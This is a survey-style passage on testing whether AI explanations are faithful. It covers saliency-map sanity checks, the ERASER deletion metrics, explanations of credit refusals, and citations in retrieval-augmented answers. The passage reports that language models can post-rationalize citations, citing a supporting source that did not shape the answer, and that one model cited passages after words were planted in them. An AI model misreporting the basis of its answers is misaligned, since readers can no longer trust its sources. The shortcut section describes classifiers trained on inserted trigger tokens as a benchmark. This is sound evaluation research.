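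Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem in the similarity measure. For two patches A and B, one factor in SSIM is

(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C),

where C is a small constant. If both patches are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A "heat map" of random speckle would therefore get an excellent score. Gradient maps of deep networks are rather noisy, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

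Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, so the lake should stay dark in the map. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. If one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a unit with random weights, by the paper's formula. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomized one layer of such a network, its class scores still correlated with the original scores, and a faithful map should reflect that.

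This helps explain why Guided Backpropagation does worse than the plain gradient under randomization, but much better when researchers blur the highlighted patches and measure how far the class score falls. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomization only as a yes-or-no check on whether the map depends on the weights at all.

A heat map that changes when the model's weights are randomized may still be unfaithful, since random noise would also differ each time. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) both call sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient. The single-digit example suggests that it is necessary only when the randomization changes which pixels the model responds to.

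### Revised tests and current practice

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs to the test. The Smooth version averages the maps over about 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and randomizes from the bottom layer up so that no trained layer feeds into a randomized one. The averaging removed some of noisy methods' advantage. On one network, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34.

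Their Efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It sorts each map's values into bins and computes the entropy, which is high when the values are spread evenly over the bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy after randomizing the whole network:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before.

A random network should produce a more disordered map, with higher entropy. On this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. Random maps correctly scored lower than under the original test, but Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad still ranked below them in some settings. The measure also doesn't depend on where the highlighted pixels are, so a rise in entropy can't show that the original map highlighted the right ones.

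The researchers then rated the reliability of the tests themselves on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across their settings, and the Efficient version scored between 0.55 and 0.74, a modest improvement. The heat maps from every method they tried changed to some degree, so every method passed the yes-or-no check.

The test is still widely used. *Unifying VXAI* lists it among the standard fidelity metrics, and papers from 2026 run it, often with precautions. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism and reports similarity after randomizing the whole network. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on a medical image classifier with built-in heat maps, the result depends on the measure of similarity. After full randomization, the built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, which suggests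 that it failed the test. But the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative values, since any two of them point in roughly the same direction.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces a heat-map method. After the model's last three layers were randomized, the method's pixel rankings still had a correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. The paper cites the test's known shortcomings and treats it as a complementary diagnostic, which is fair. But Binder and colleagues' argument implies only partial similarity, so a correlation of about 1.00 is still a bad sign.

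Outside medicine, too, the heat maps that look best are not always the ones that depend most on the model. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, SmoothGrad highlighted the diseased spots on leaves more often than Grad-CAM did. The researchers then randomized the model and compared the new maps with the originals on 40 apple images. With only the final classifier layer randomized, the correlation was 0.75 for SmoothGrad and 0.39 for Grad-CAM. With the whole network randomized, it was 0.26 and 0.18. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails this test and that readers should consider this when interpreting its better pointing score. Cedro and Chlebus found a similar separation when they compared models instead of methods. Pretraining a classifier on other images made its heat maps depend more on the learned weights, but did not consistently bring them closer to the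 areas that experts had marked.

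## Highlighted words in text: agreement with people and effect on the prediction

When an explanation highlights words in a text, researchers can score its relevance by checking whether people marked the same words, and its faithfulness by deleting those words and running the model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark, *ERASER*, that does both. It combines seven existing datasets, including movie reviews, factual claims to check against a source text, and reports of clinical trials. In each dataset, annotators had marked the words or sentences that support the correct answer.

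### Two scores for the same highlight

The benchmark's relevance score measures how much the model's highlights overlap with the annotators'. For methods that give every word an input weight, it works like the overlap score in the chest X-ray study. Annotators don't all mark the same words. DeYoung and colleagues measured their agreement on six datasets, and after correction for chance it ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Annotators may also stop once they have marked enough to justify the answer, and a method then loses precision for highlighting good evidence that they left unmarked. For this reason, the researchers collected fuller markings for three of the datasets.

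To score faithfulness, let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original answer when it reads the text x, and let r be the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words the model relied on should lower its confidence. It should also have low sufficiency, because those words alone should be enough for the model to give the same answer. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a rationale that is more sufficient in the everyday sense gets a lower score. Either score can be negative if removing words makes the model more confident.

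Applying these formulas to input weights requires a cutoff. ERASER takes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages the results. It also allows a single cutoff at the average length of the human rationales, so people's markings can influence how many words the test removes, but not which ones.

The table compares attention weights and LIME weights, with random weights as a control. Attention weights are numbers inside the network that set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text. LIME gets its weights by masking random words many times and fitting a simple model to the changes in the output. The classifier is the same within each row, so any difference comes from the weights.

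| Dataset | Overlap: attention | Overlap: LIME | Overlap: random | Compreh.: attention | Compreh.: LIME | Compreh.: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| Fact-checking | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
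| Sentence pairs | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

On each of the first three datasets, attention agreed best with people, followed by gradients and then LIME. The order was reversed when the three methods were ranked by comprehensiveness, which measures the effect on the prediction. On the commonsense questions, LIME agreed with the annotators less than random weights did, yet removing its top words reduced the model's confidence about three times as much as removing random words.

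The two scores sometimes agree. LIME came first on both for fact-checking and sentence pairs, though it has some advantage in the faithfulness test because it gets its weights by masking words and the test removes words. The largest gap between the scores in the study was on clinical trial reports, where attention had an overlap of 0.506, compared with 0.014 for random weights, but a comprehensiveness of −0.002. This gap is weak evidence of a conflict because the classifier was poor at its task and no method's words affected its output much.

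The conflict between agreement with people and effect on the prediction also appears in methods developed after 2019. Sun compared highlights of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. Phrase pairs did best on most properties, but there was a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotations.

### When removing and keeping give opposite answers

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also conflict. Suppose a classifier gives the review "This film is never dull and never silly" a 0.90 probability of being positive. One rationale is both occurrences of "never", and another is the phrase "never dull".

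| Rationale | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never", "never" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| "never dull" | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The first rationale is much better on comprehensiveness and the second is much better on sufficiency. This is because the review contains two positive phrases, "never dull" and "never silly". Either is enough for a positive answer, so deleting one changes little. Deleting both copies of "never" leaves a film that is dull and silly, but on their own those two words don't indicate whether the review is positive. In general, redundant evidence lowers the comprehensiveness of any rationale that contains only one copy of it, even if the model used that copy.

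The same kind of reversal occurs with real classifiers. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, applied four weighting methods to the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". By sufficiency, LIME ranked last and a method that omits one word at a time ranked first. They also measured the fraction of words they had to delete, starting with the highest-weighted, before the label changed. On that measure, LIME ranked first and the omission method last.

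The reversals that Shanklin and colleagues prove possible can occur between any two of three common measures. Besides comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they consider infidelity, which scores the weights themselves and needs no cutoff. If φ is the list of weights and I is a change subtracted from the input, then

infidelity = the average over I of (φ·I − [m(x) − m(x − I)])².

The term φ·I is the score drop that the weights predict, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. If each change removes a single word, the predicted drop is that word's weight. Lower infidelity is better.

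Their proof uses an invented model with four input features, which could be four words, and a full score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table gives three sets of weights for this model. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two features with the highest weights form the rationale.

| Weights | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
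|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each set of weights does best on one measure, again partly because of redundancy. Removing feature 3 lowers the score by 2 points and removing feature 4 lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19, because either feature can largely replace the other. Infidelity doesn't capture this if it is computed by removing only one feature at a time. The model isn't erratic either, since removing a feature never raises its score.

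### What a highlight claims

Shanklin and colleagues sort eight faithfulness criteria into three families, according to what each takes the explanation to claim:

- Correspondence criteria require the weights to match the changes in the score. Infidelity is one. Another checks whether the total weight of a group of features correlates with the drop in the score when a baseline value replaces them.
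- Dependence criteria require the score to move when someone disturbs the highlighted features. This family contains comprehensiveness and two relatives that remove or perturb features in order of importance.
- Criteria of retained support and invariance require the highlighted features to keep the score high, or require the score to stay put when someone disturbs everything else. Sufficiency belongs here, along with a test that restores features one by one and records how quickly the score recovers.

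Such criteria could disagree because researchers mean different things by faithfulness, or because they measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue for another reason, building on their point that an explanation must make a definite claim before it can be faithful. They call the requirement "incompletely specified" because it leaves open which altered inputs to compare, which response counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the comparisons.

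In the film example, it is true that the answer depends on "never", and also true that "never dull" is enough for it. The two rationales conflict only if both answer the same question. If Shanklin and colleagues are right, then looking for the most accurate metric won't resolve the disagreement. (Their own test case is the notice that a US lender sends after refusing credit.)

Shanklin and colleagues argue convincingly that the eight criteria share one standard of accuracy, but their framework partly guarantees this conclusion. It only admits tests that compare the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, and excludes tests that retrain the model. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal steps has a different standard. Shanklin and colleagues mention such a view as a possible rival and limit their conclusion to weights and rationales.

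*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also describes the existing measures as "inequivalent". One measure it includes checks whether the weights add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for a reference input. This check is nearly uninformative for some methods, because they pass it by construction whatever the model does.

### Texts unlike any the model has seen

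The main technical objection to deleting words is that it can leave text such as "never never", which is unlike the real reviews the classifier in the example would have learned from. If the score falls, the deletion may have removed important evidence, or the strange input may have caused the drop.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this usual objection is too weak. For a single trained model, the cause of the drop is clear, because replacing words changed the output. They object instead that training data doesn't determine how a model responds to inputs unlike that data. The response depends heavily on chance factors such as the network's random starting weights.

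In one thought experiment, a classifier has learned the sentiment of single words. A researcher measures how much a word matters by replacing it with a blank symbol and comparing the outputs. The blank never appeared in training, so the classifier's response to it is more or less arbitrary, and every word's importance score depends on that response. People expect highlighted words to show what the model learned, but these highlights partly reflect how the model was initialized.

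The objection matters in practice. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised comprehensiveness scores on ERASER's movie reviews by an average of 0.59 without changing the predictions or highlights on ordinary text.

One remedy is to remove words less disruptively. Hase and colleagues removed the same randomly chosen words by five methods and measured how often the classifier still gave the right label. Because every method removed the same words, a smaller loss of accuracy suggests a less unusual input. The two best methods were replacing each word with a mask symbol and stopping the network from attending to it. Replacing words with zeros was up to 10 points worse on one dataset of movie reviews. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

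A stronger remedy is to train the model on reduced texts as well. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its words. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Accuracy on reduced texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the method of removing words hardly mattered any more.

Training on fragments also changed the faithfulness scores substantially. LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52 to 36 points on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, and from 34 to 22 on fact-checking. Hase and colleagues attribute such drops to the original models, whose confidence unfamiliar fragments could easily push to 0 or 1. But training on fragments may also make a classifier depend less on any particular word, in which case part of the drop reflects a change in the model rather than a better measurement.

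In their experiments, they also generated up to about a thousand random rationales per text as a control and kept the one that scored best. These rationales beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. When a rationale is chosen for its score, the score is no longer independent evidence that the rationale is faithful.

Some researchers instead use a procedure called ROAR, in which they delete the highest-weighted features from all the training and test examples, train a new model, and measure how much accuracy it loses. The new model is trained on reduced inputs, but Hsia and colleagues object that it isn't the model being explained. ROAR also can't score a single explanation. Sun describes refinements that perturb the network's representations of words instead of deleting the words, or that rescale the scores to make them comparable across models. These may reduce the problem, but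 they still test only one kind of dependence between the highlight and the prediction.

### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

Knowing the correct answer in advance avoids much of this difficulty. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) begins with a case where the answer is not known. Four common methods explained one classifier's verdict on the same movie review. One gave the word "eastwood" the highest weight in the text, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling weight. A developer who suspected that the classifier was reacting to actors' names could not have told from these results whether it was.

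The researchers taught classifiers a rule they had invented by inserting made-up tokens into copies of real texts and letting the tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, one token made the label "positive" and another made it "negative". In a harder version, both tokens appeared and their order determined the label. These examples made the training set 20% larger. In the versions that used two tokens, the researchers also scattered single tokens through ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a token's mere presence would not look unusual.

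Two checks confirmed that the classifiers used the shortcut. On new texts with the tokens, they were at least 99.7% accurate. Classifiers trained without the shortcut scored 50% on the same texts, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts could have revealed the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points.

A faithful method should therefore give the planted tokens the highest weights. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, for long movie reviews and two kinds of network. BERT is a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, and an LSTM is an older type that reads words in sequence. Each word enters either network as a list of numbers, so its gradient is also a list, which researchers can reduce to one weight by taking its vector length or averaging its entries.

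| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

No method is best in every case. Gradient length was nearly perfect for BERT but found only about half of each pair in the LSTM. Details that papers often leave out mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking its length made the results much worse, perhaps because positive and negative entries cancel. The table shows one of the better versions of Integrated Gradients, which compares the text with mask symbols. Its score for ordered pairs in BERT fell from 0.61 to 0.27 when padding symbols were used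 instead.

Success with a single token also didn't predict success with two. For the LSTM on these reviews, gradient × input found every planted token when the label depended on one token, but only 35% of the planted tokens when a second token also had to be present.

This is probably the most convincing faithfulness test for highlights, because it doesn't depend on deleting anything and the researchers know what the model relied on.

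The test evaluates methods, but it cannot check a particular highlight from an ordinary classifier, where nobody planted the basis for the predictions. A method that finds conspicuous made-up tokens may do worse when the evidence is spread over a paragraph. The results come from a single trained copy of each classifier. Even a perfect score on the ordered pair means only that the method highlighted both tokens. The highlight would not show that their order decided the label, and Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that input weights do not reveal a model's logic.

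### Testing the metrics themselves

Chan and colleagues tested six faithfulness metrics on pairs of explanations, one from a real weighting method and one made of random weights. They recorded how often each metric gave the real one a better score, using 8,000 pairs for each of three datasets and two kinds of classifier. Comprehensiveness did so in 77% of pairs for BERT and 76% for the other network, and sufficiency in 74% and 75%. The worst metric, which checks whether deleting the most important word changes the label, did so in 8% and 10%. Its rates are low because usually neither deletion changes the label, and a tie counts as a failure.

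Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because of this evidence and because both are fast. But random weights are easy to beat, and researchers mostly use these metrics to choose between two reasonable methods. The study also had to assume that the real methods were more faithful. Two of its six sources of "faithful" weights work by removing words, which suits metrics that also remove words. Two others average the entries of a gradient or of an Integrated Gradients result, and the plain version of that averaging failed badly in the shortcut tests.

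Zaman and Srivastava's pairs of altered models are a harder test because both explanations in each pair are sensible. No metric passed it reliably, and their further experiments suggest that yes-or-no scoring is partly responsible. One metric replaces a model's written reasoning with dots and checks whether the answer changes. On simple factual questions, it identified the faithful explanation in 0.8% of pairs with yes-or-no scoring and in 82% when it used the change in the answer's probability. With a second model, the probability-based version reached only 28%. Using larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, did not consistently improve the results.

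These experiments used written explanations, so the percentages don't apply to highlighted words, but some of the problems do, including unnatural inputs. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that one metric behaved erratically because it cuts an explanation off partway, which can leave the model with an incomplete sentence.

Sun trained models to do better on one faithfulness metric for step-by-step reasoning, then measured them on others. The gains didn't consistently transfer. Sun concludes that the metrics capture different aspects of faithfulness and that researchers should report several of them together.

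## Reasons given for refusing a loan

Faithfulness metrics disagree partly because it is unclear what highlighted words are meant to show about the model. The letter that a US lender sends after refusing someone credit is a more definite explanation. Federal law requires the lender to give its "principal reasons", and the letter has two known purposes, one that depends on faithfulness and one that depends on relevance.

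### What a lender has to disclose

The duty to give reasons goes back to the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, in which the U.S. Congress put the ban on discrimination by lenders and the rules on "reasons for adverse action" in the same section of the statute. Adverse actions include refusing credit and making unfavorable changes to existing credit.

In the legislative history, Shanklin and colleagues find two purposes for requiring lenders to explain refusals. The first is to discourage discrimination, on the theory that creditors who "know they must explain their decisions" are less likely to discriminate. This requires faithful reasons. Otherwise, a lender could refuse someone because of their race and blame their income. The second is to educate applicants about where they fell short, which requires relevant reasons, so that they can improve their finances or correct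 an error in their records.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that uses a credit scoring system may disclose only "those factors actually scored in the system", and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The CFPB does not require a fixed number of reasons, but it considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

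Vague reasons are not acceptable either. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, by the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the regulation's rule that a lender can't merely cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score. A lender also can't just tick the closest item on a standard form. In an example from the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a lender that considers references from banks but not from finance companies should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". Most applicants would find the two phrases equally sensible, but only the first describes what the lender did.

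The official interpretation strictly requires reasons to be faithful but requires rather little relevance. A lender must disclose the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if its connection with creditworthiness "may not be clear to the applicant". People rating the quality of reasons would probably give this one a low score. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant refused because of their car's age may never learn whether the car was too old, let alone why that matters.

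### The law in 2026

The CFPB issued two circulars about these notices, one on complex algorithms and one on the proper use of the sample forms. Shanklin and colleagues explain that the agency held that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page shows that it withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025. They were among 67 guidance documents the agency withdrew that day, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* describes the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

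The duty remains because it comes from the statute and Regulation B, not the circulars. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page still lists notification of adverse action among the topics Regulation B covers. It also describes a rule of April 22, 2026 that removed the "effects test". Under that test, a lending policy that looked neutral could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group. The change took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The rule kept the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, the kind of discrimination the notices mainly target.

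### From a risk score to a short list

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose a way to choose the reasons when the decision comes from a complicated model. They worked at Wells Fargo, and the bank later filed a patent application for the procedure. The model predicts the probability p that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone whose probability is above a threshold. The procedure uses the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because credit models tend to be simpler on that scale. It has four steps:

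1. Group fields that measure much the same thing, such as several measures of late payment, into factors that the lender can explain to an applicant.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference in log-odds between the applicant and the reference among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

The third step is easy if the model simply adds up the effects of its factors. But factors often interact, so the effect of changing one from the reference's value to the applicant's can depend on which others have already changed. The procedure therefore uses Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games and average a factor's effect over every possible order of changes. For two factors, the first one's share is

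E₁ = ½ [f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + ½ [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)],

where f is the log-odds, D₁ and D₂ are the declined applicant's values, and A₁ and A₂ are the reference's. The shares always add up to the whole difference. Computing them only requires running the model on mixtures of the two profiles, of which there are 2ᴷ for K factors.

Some mixed profiles make no sense, such as one with money past due but no late accounts, and the model has learned nothing about such profiles. Deleting words from a text causes the same problem. Grouping the late-payment fields reduces the problem here, because they all change together.

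Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on 50,000 simulated credit card customers with ten fields each. They set the threshold at a 25% probability of default and used the 75th percentile of each field as the reference, which had a default probability of 1.6%. The table shows how they divided the difference for two declined applicants. Inquiries are lenders' requests to see a person's credit history, and utilization is the share of available credit a person is using.

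| Factor | Applicant with 29.4% default probability | Applicant with 85.8% default probability |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 1.925 (59.4%) | 1.785 (30.2%) |
| Inquiries | 1.173 (36.2%) | 0 |
| Late payments | 0 | 4.476 (75.7%) |
| Balances | 0.126 (3.9%) | −0.328 (−5.5%) |
| Utilization | 0.018 (0.5%) | −0.018 (−0.3%) |

The first applicant's notice would name credit history and inquiries, and the second's would name late payments and credit history. Without grouping, three of the second applicant's four largest reasons would have been about late payment. The separate shares of those three fields add up to 4.546, while their share as a group is 4.476. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a group's Shapley value does not generally equal the sum of its members' values.

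Nair and colleagues consider the grouped factors easier to explain to applicants, but they report no test with applicants, so the relevance of these notices is still unmeasured. Grouping can also make a reason too vague. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that if a group of fields about revolving credit has a large share, the lender still doesn't know whether to name high utilization, a high balance or a low limit. The CFPB's example of bank references suggests that lenders should be specific about factors they consider separately, so a lender may need to check the individual fields in the group before writing the notice.

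Nair and colleagues also tried to make the reasons sensible by constraining the model. In their neural network, six of the ten fields could move the predicted risk in only one direction, so more late accounts could never make an applicant look safer. The constraint did not reduce accuracy on new customers, for whom the constrained network scored 0.797 on a standard measure (AUC) and an unconstrained one scored 0.787. Constraining the model is a better way to get plausible reasons than rewriting the explanation, because the reasons still describe the model the lender uses.

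### Which approved applicant to compare with

The shares explain a difference between two profiles, so they depend on the reference. Suppose a model's log-odds fall by 0.1 for each year of credit history and rise by 0.3 for each inquiry. An applicant with 3 years of history and 5 inquiries is refused credit, and the lender considers two possible references:

| Reference profile | Share for credit history | Share for inquiries |
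|---|---|---|
| Excellent: 20 years, no inquiries | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Barely approved: 4 years, 1 inquiry | 0.1 | 1.2 |

If the lender gives only one reason, it will name credit history when it uses the first reference and inquiries when it uses the second. Each set of shares is accurate for its own comparison. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes more generally that shares can add up exactly without showing that the lender chose an appropriate reference.

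According to Nair and colleagues, a common practice is to use reference values at or near the best possible ones. They think a percentile such as the median is arguably more reasonable. The nearest point at which the model would approve the loan is the most favorable reference for the applicant, because it shows the smallest change that would have been enough. But the boundary between approval and refusal is an estimate, and a lender might struggle to explain to customers why each had a different reference. The lender could also look for the nearest approved point by changing only the factors the applicant can readily improve.

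Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the boundary, since a notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. They cite the official interpretation, which gives two examples of acceptable methods. One compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The other uses the average of all applicants, so the rules allow a reference near the boundary but don't require one.

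The Wells Fargo demonstration used a reference far from the approval boundary. The boundary, a 25% probability of default, is about −1.10 in log-odds, and the first declined applicant was at −0.88. This applicant missed approval by only 0.22, but the procedure divided up the full difference of 3.24 between the applicant and the reference. A modest improvement in either credit history or inquiries would probably have been enough for approval, but the percentages in the table don't show this.

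### A penalty that takes two factors

Even with a suitable reference, the Shapley calculation can leave out the factors an applicant would most want to know about. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history, high utilization, late payments (delinquency) and many inquiries. The short history and high utilization add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

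If the history is the first to change from the reference's value to the applicant's, it adds nothing, and the utilization then adds 4. In the opposite order, the history adds the 4. Each feature's average contribution is 2.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
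| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the utilization figure was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Four reasons would cover every factor in this example, but the same omission could occur whenever a model has more factors than the notice can list. Applicants in Colorado may soon have another way to find such mistakes. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that a law taking effect on January 1 will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan and give them a way to correct inaccuracies.

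One reason to use Shapley values instead of ranking factors by the last column of the table is that the column counts the joint penalty twice. Its numbers add up to 13.5, although the four factors together raise the log-odds by only 9.5.

Shanklin and colleagues also give a counterexample to the alternative, which ranks factors by the effect of improving each one alone. Suppose the penalty applies if *either* of two factors is adverse, and both are adverse for the applicant. Improving only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking gives both factors zero. If the penalty were again 4, the notice would omit the largest penalty in the application.

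The Shapley shares in this second case are still 2 and 2, since whichever factor changes first adds the full 4. The Wells Fargo procedure would therefore produce the same notice for both models. The applicant would need different advice, though, because improving either factor removes the penalty under the first model, while the second model requires improving both.

Whether the notice is faithful depends on what "principal reasons" means. "Delinquency and inquiries" is true of the first model if the phrase means the factors with the largest shares of the difference, but false if it means the factors whose correction would help this applicant most. The regulation doesn't settle which meaning applies, and neither do Shanklin and colleagues. They conclude that anyone who uses the Shapley ranking needs to justify choosing which reasons to disclose by their shares of responsibility.

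A faithfulness score can't supply that justification if it already assumes one of the two meanings. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of reasons, picking those with the largest Shapley shares maximizes a particular faithfulness score. The score replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values and measures whether the log-odds fall further when the group contains more of the named factors. Any notice that the Wells Fargo procedure selects therefore gets the highest score possible for its number of reasons, including the notice that omits utilization.

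The notice's two purposes call for different tests. To help applicants improve or correct their records, a lender should test what happens when particular factors change. For discouraging discrimination, it matters more whether the lender based the refusal on the factors it named. Under either test, a notice that gives income as the reason is false if the model refuses people because of their district.

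A notice can also describe the model accurately but misstate the reasons for the decision. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the person who decides may use the model's result only as guidance. Under the CFPB's interpretation, if an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review, so analyzing the model can't supply them.

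## Citations in answers drawn from retrieved documents

A search assistant explains its answer with a numbered reference to the document the answer supposedly came from, whereas a letter refusing a loan names factors in the applicant's own file.

Systems that cite retrieved documents in their answers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program finds passages that match the question and puts the best few, often five, into a language model's prompt. The model writes an answer and marks its statements with passage numbers such as "[1]".

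*A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes two ways of adding citations. The model can write them along with the answer, or the system can look for sources after the answer is finished. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call citations added afterward unfaithful by design, because the system picks them without regard to how the model produced the answer. Citations that the model writes along with the answer may be faithful, but they are not guaranteed to be.

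### Support and influence

A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement it is attached to. It is faithful only if the passage also influenced the statement. Readers need correct citations to check an answer, so a correctness score is a kind of relevance score. Researchers usually compute it with an entailment classifier, a model that predicts whether the passage implies the statement.

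Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The passage is among those the system retrieved.
2. The passage supports the statement.
3. The passage had a causal effect on the statement.

They illustrate the definition with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One retrieved document says that the capital is Berlin, and another says that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. But the model may answer from what it learned in training and then cite the first document because it supports that answer. This is called post-rationalization, and the resulting citation is correct but not faithful. The reader sees the same output in both cases. A model that post-rationalizes carelessly could also cite the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin".

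Correctness is therefore necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, and it is necessary only because the definition requires it. Suppose a model reads that Berlin is Germany's largest city, wrongly concludes that it must be the capital, and cites that passage. The citation correctly identifies where the answer came from, but it fails the correctness condition because the passage doesn't support the answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) leave out that condition and require only that the model's internal computation used the document. The stricter definition suits a search assistant, whose users want sources they can check, but it combines two properties that need separate tests.

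### Planting words in another passage

In December 2024, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to give cited answers, on Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries that can be answered from Wikipedia. They took a short statement that the model had given a citation for, appended it to a different passage, and ran the model again. These statements were usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". A fragment like this asserts nothing, so a model that cites passages for the evidence they contain should not cite the altered passage for it.

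The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but the original answer had not cited it, and 55% when the original answer had cited it for something else. The experiment had no control to show how often the model would have cited these passages without the planted words.

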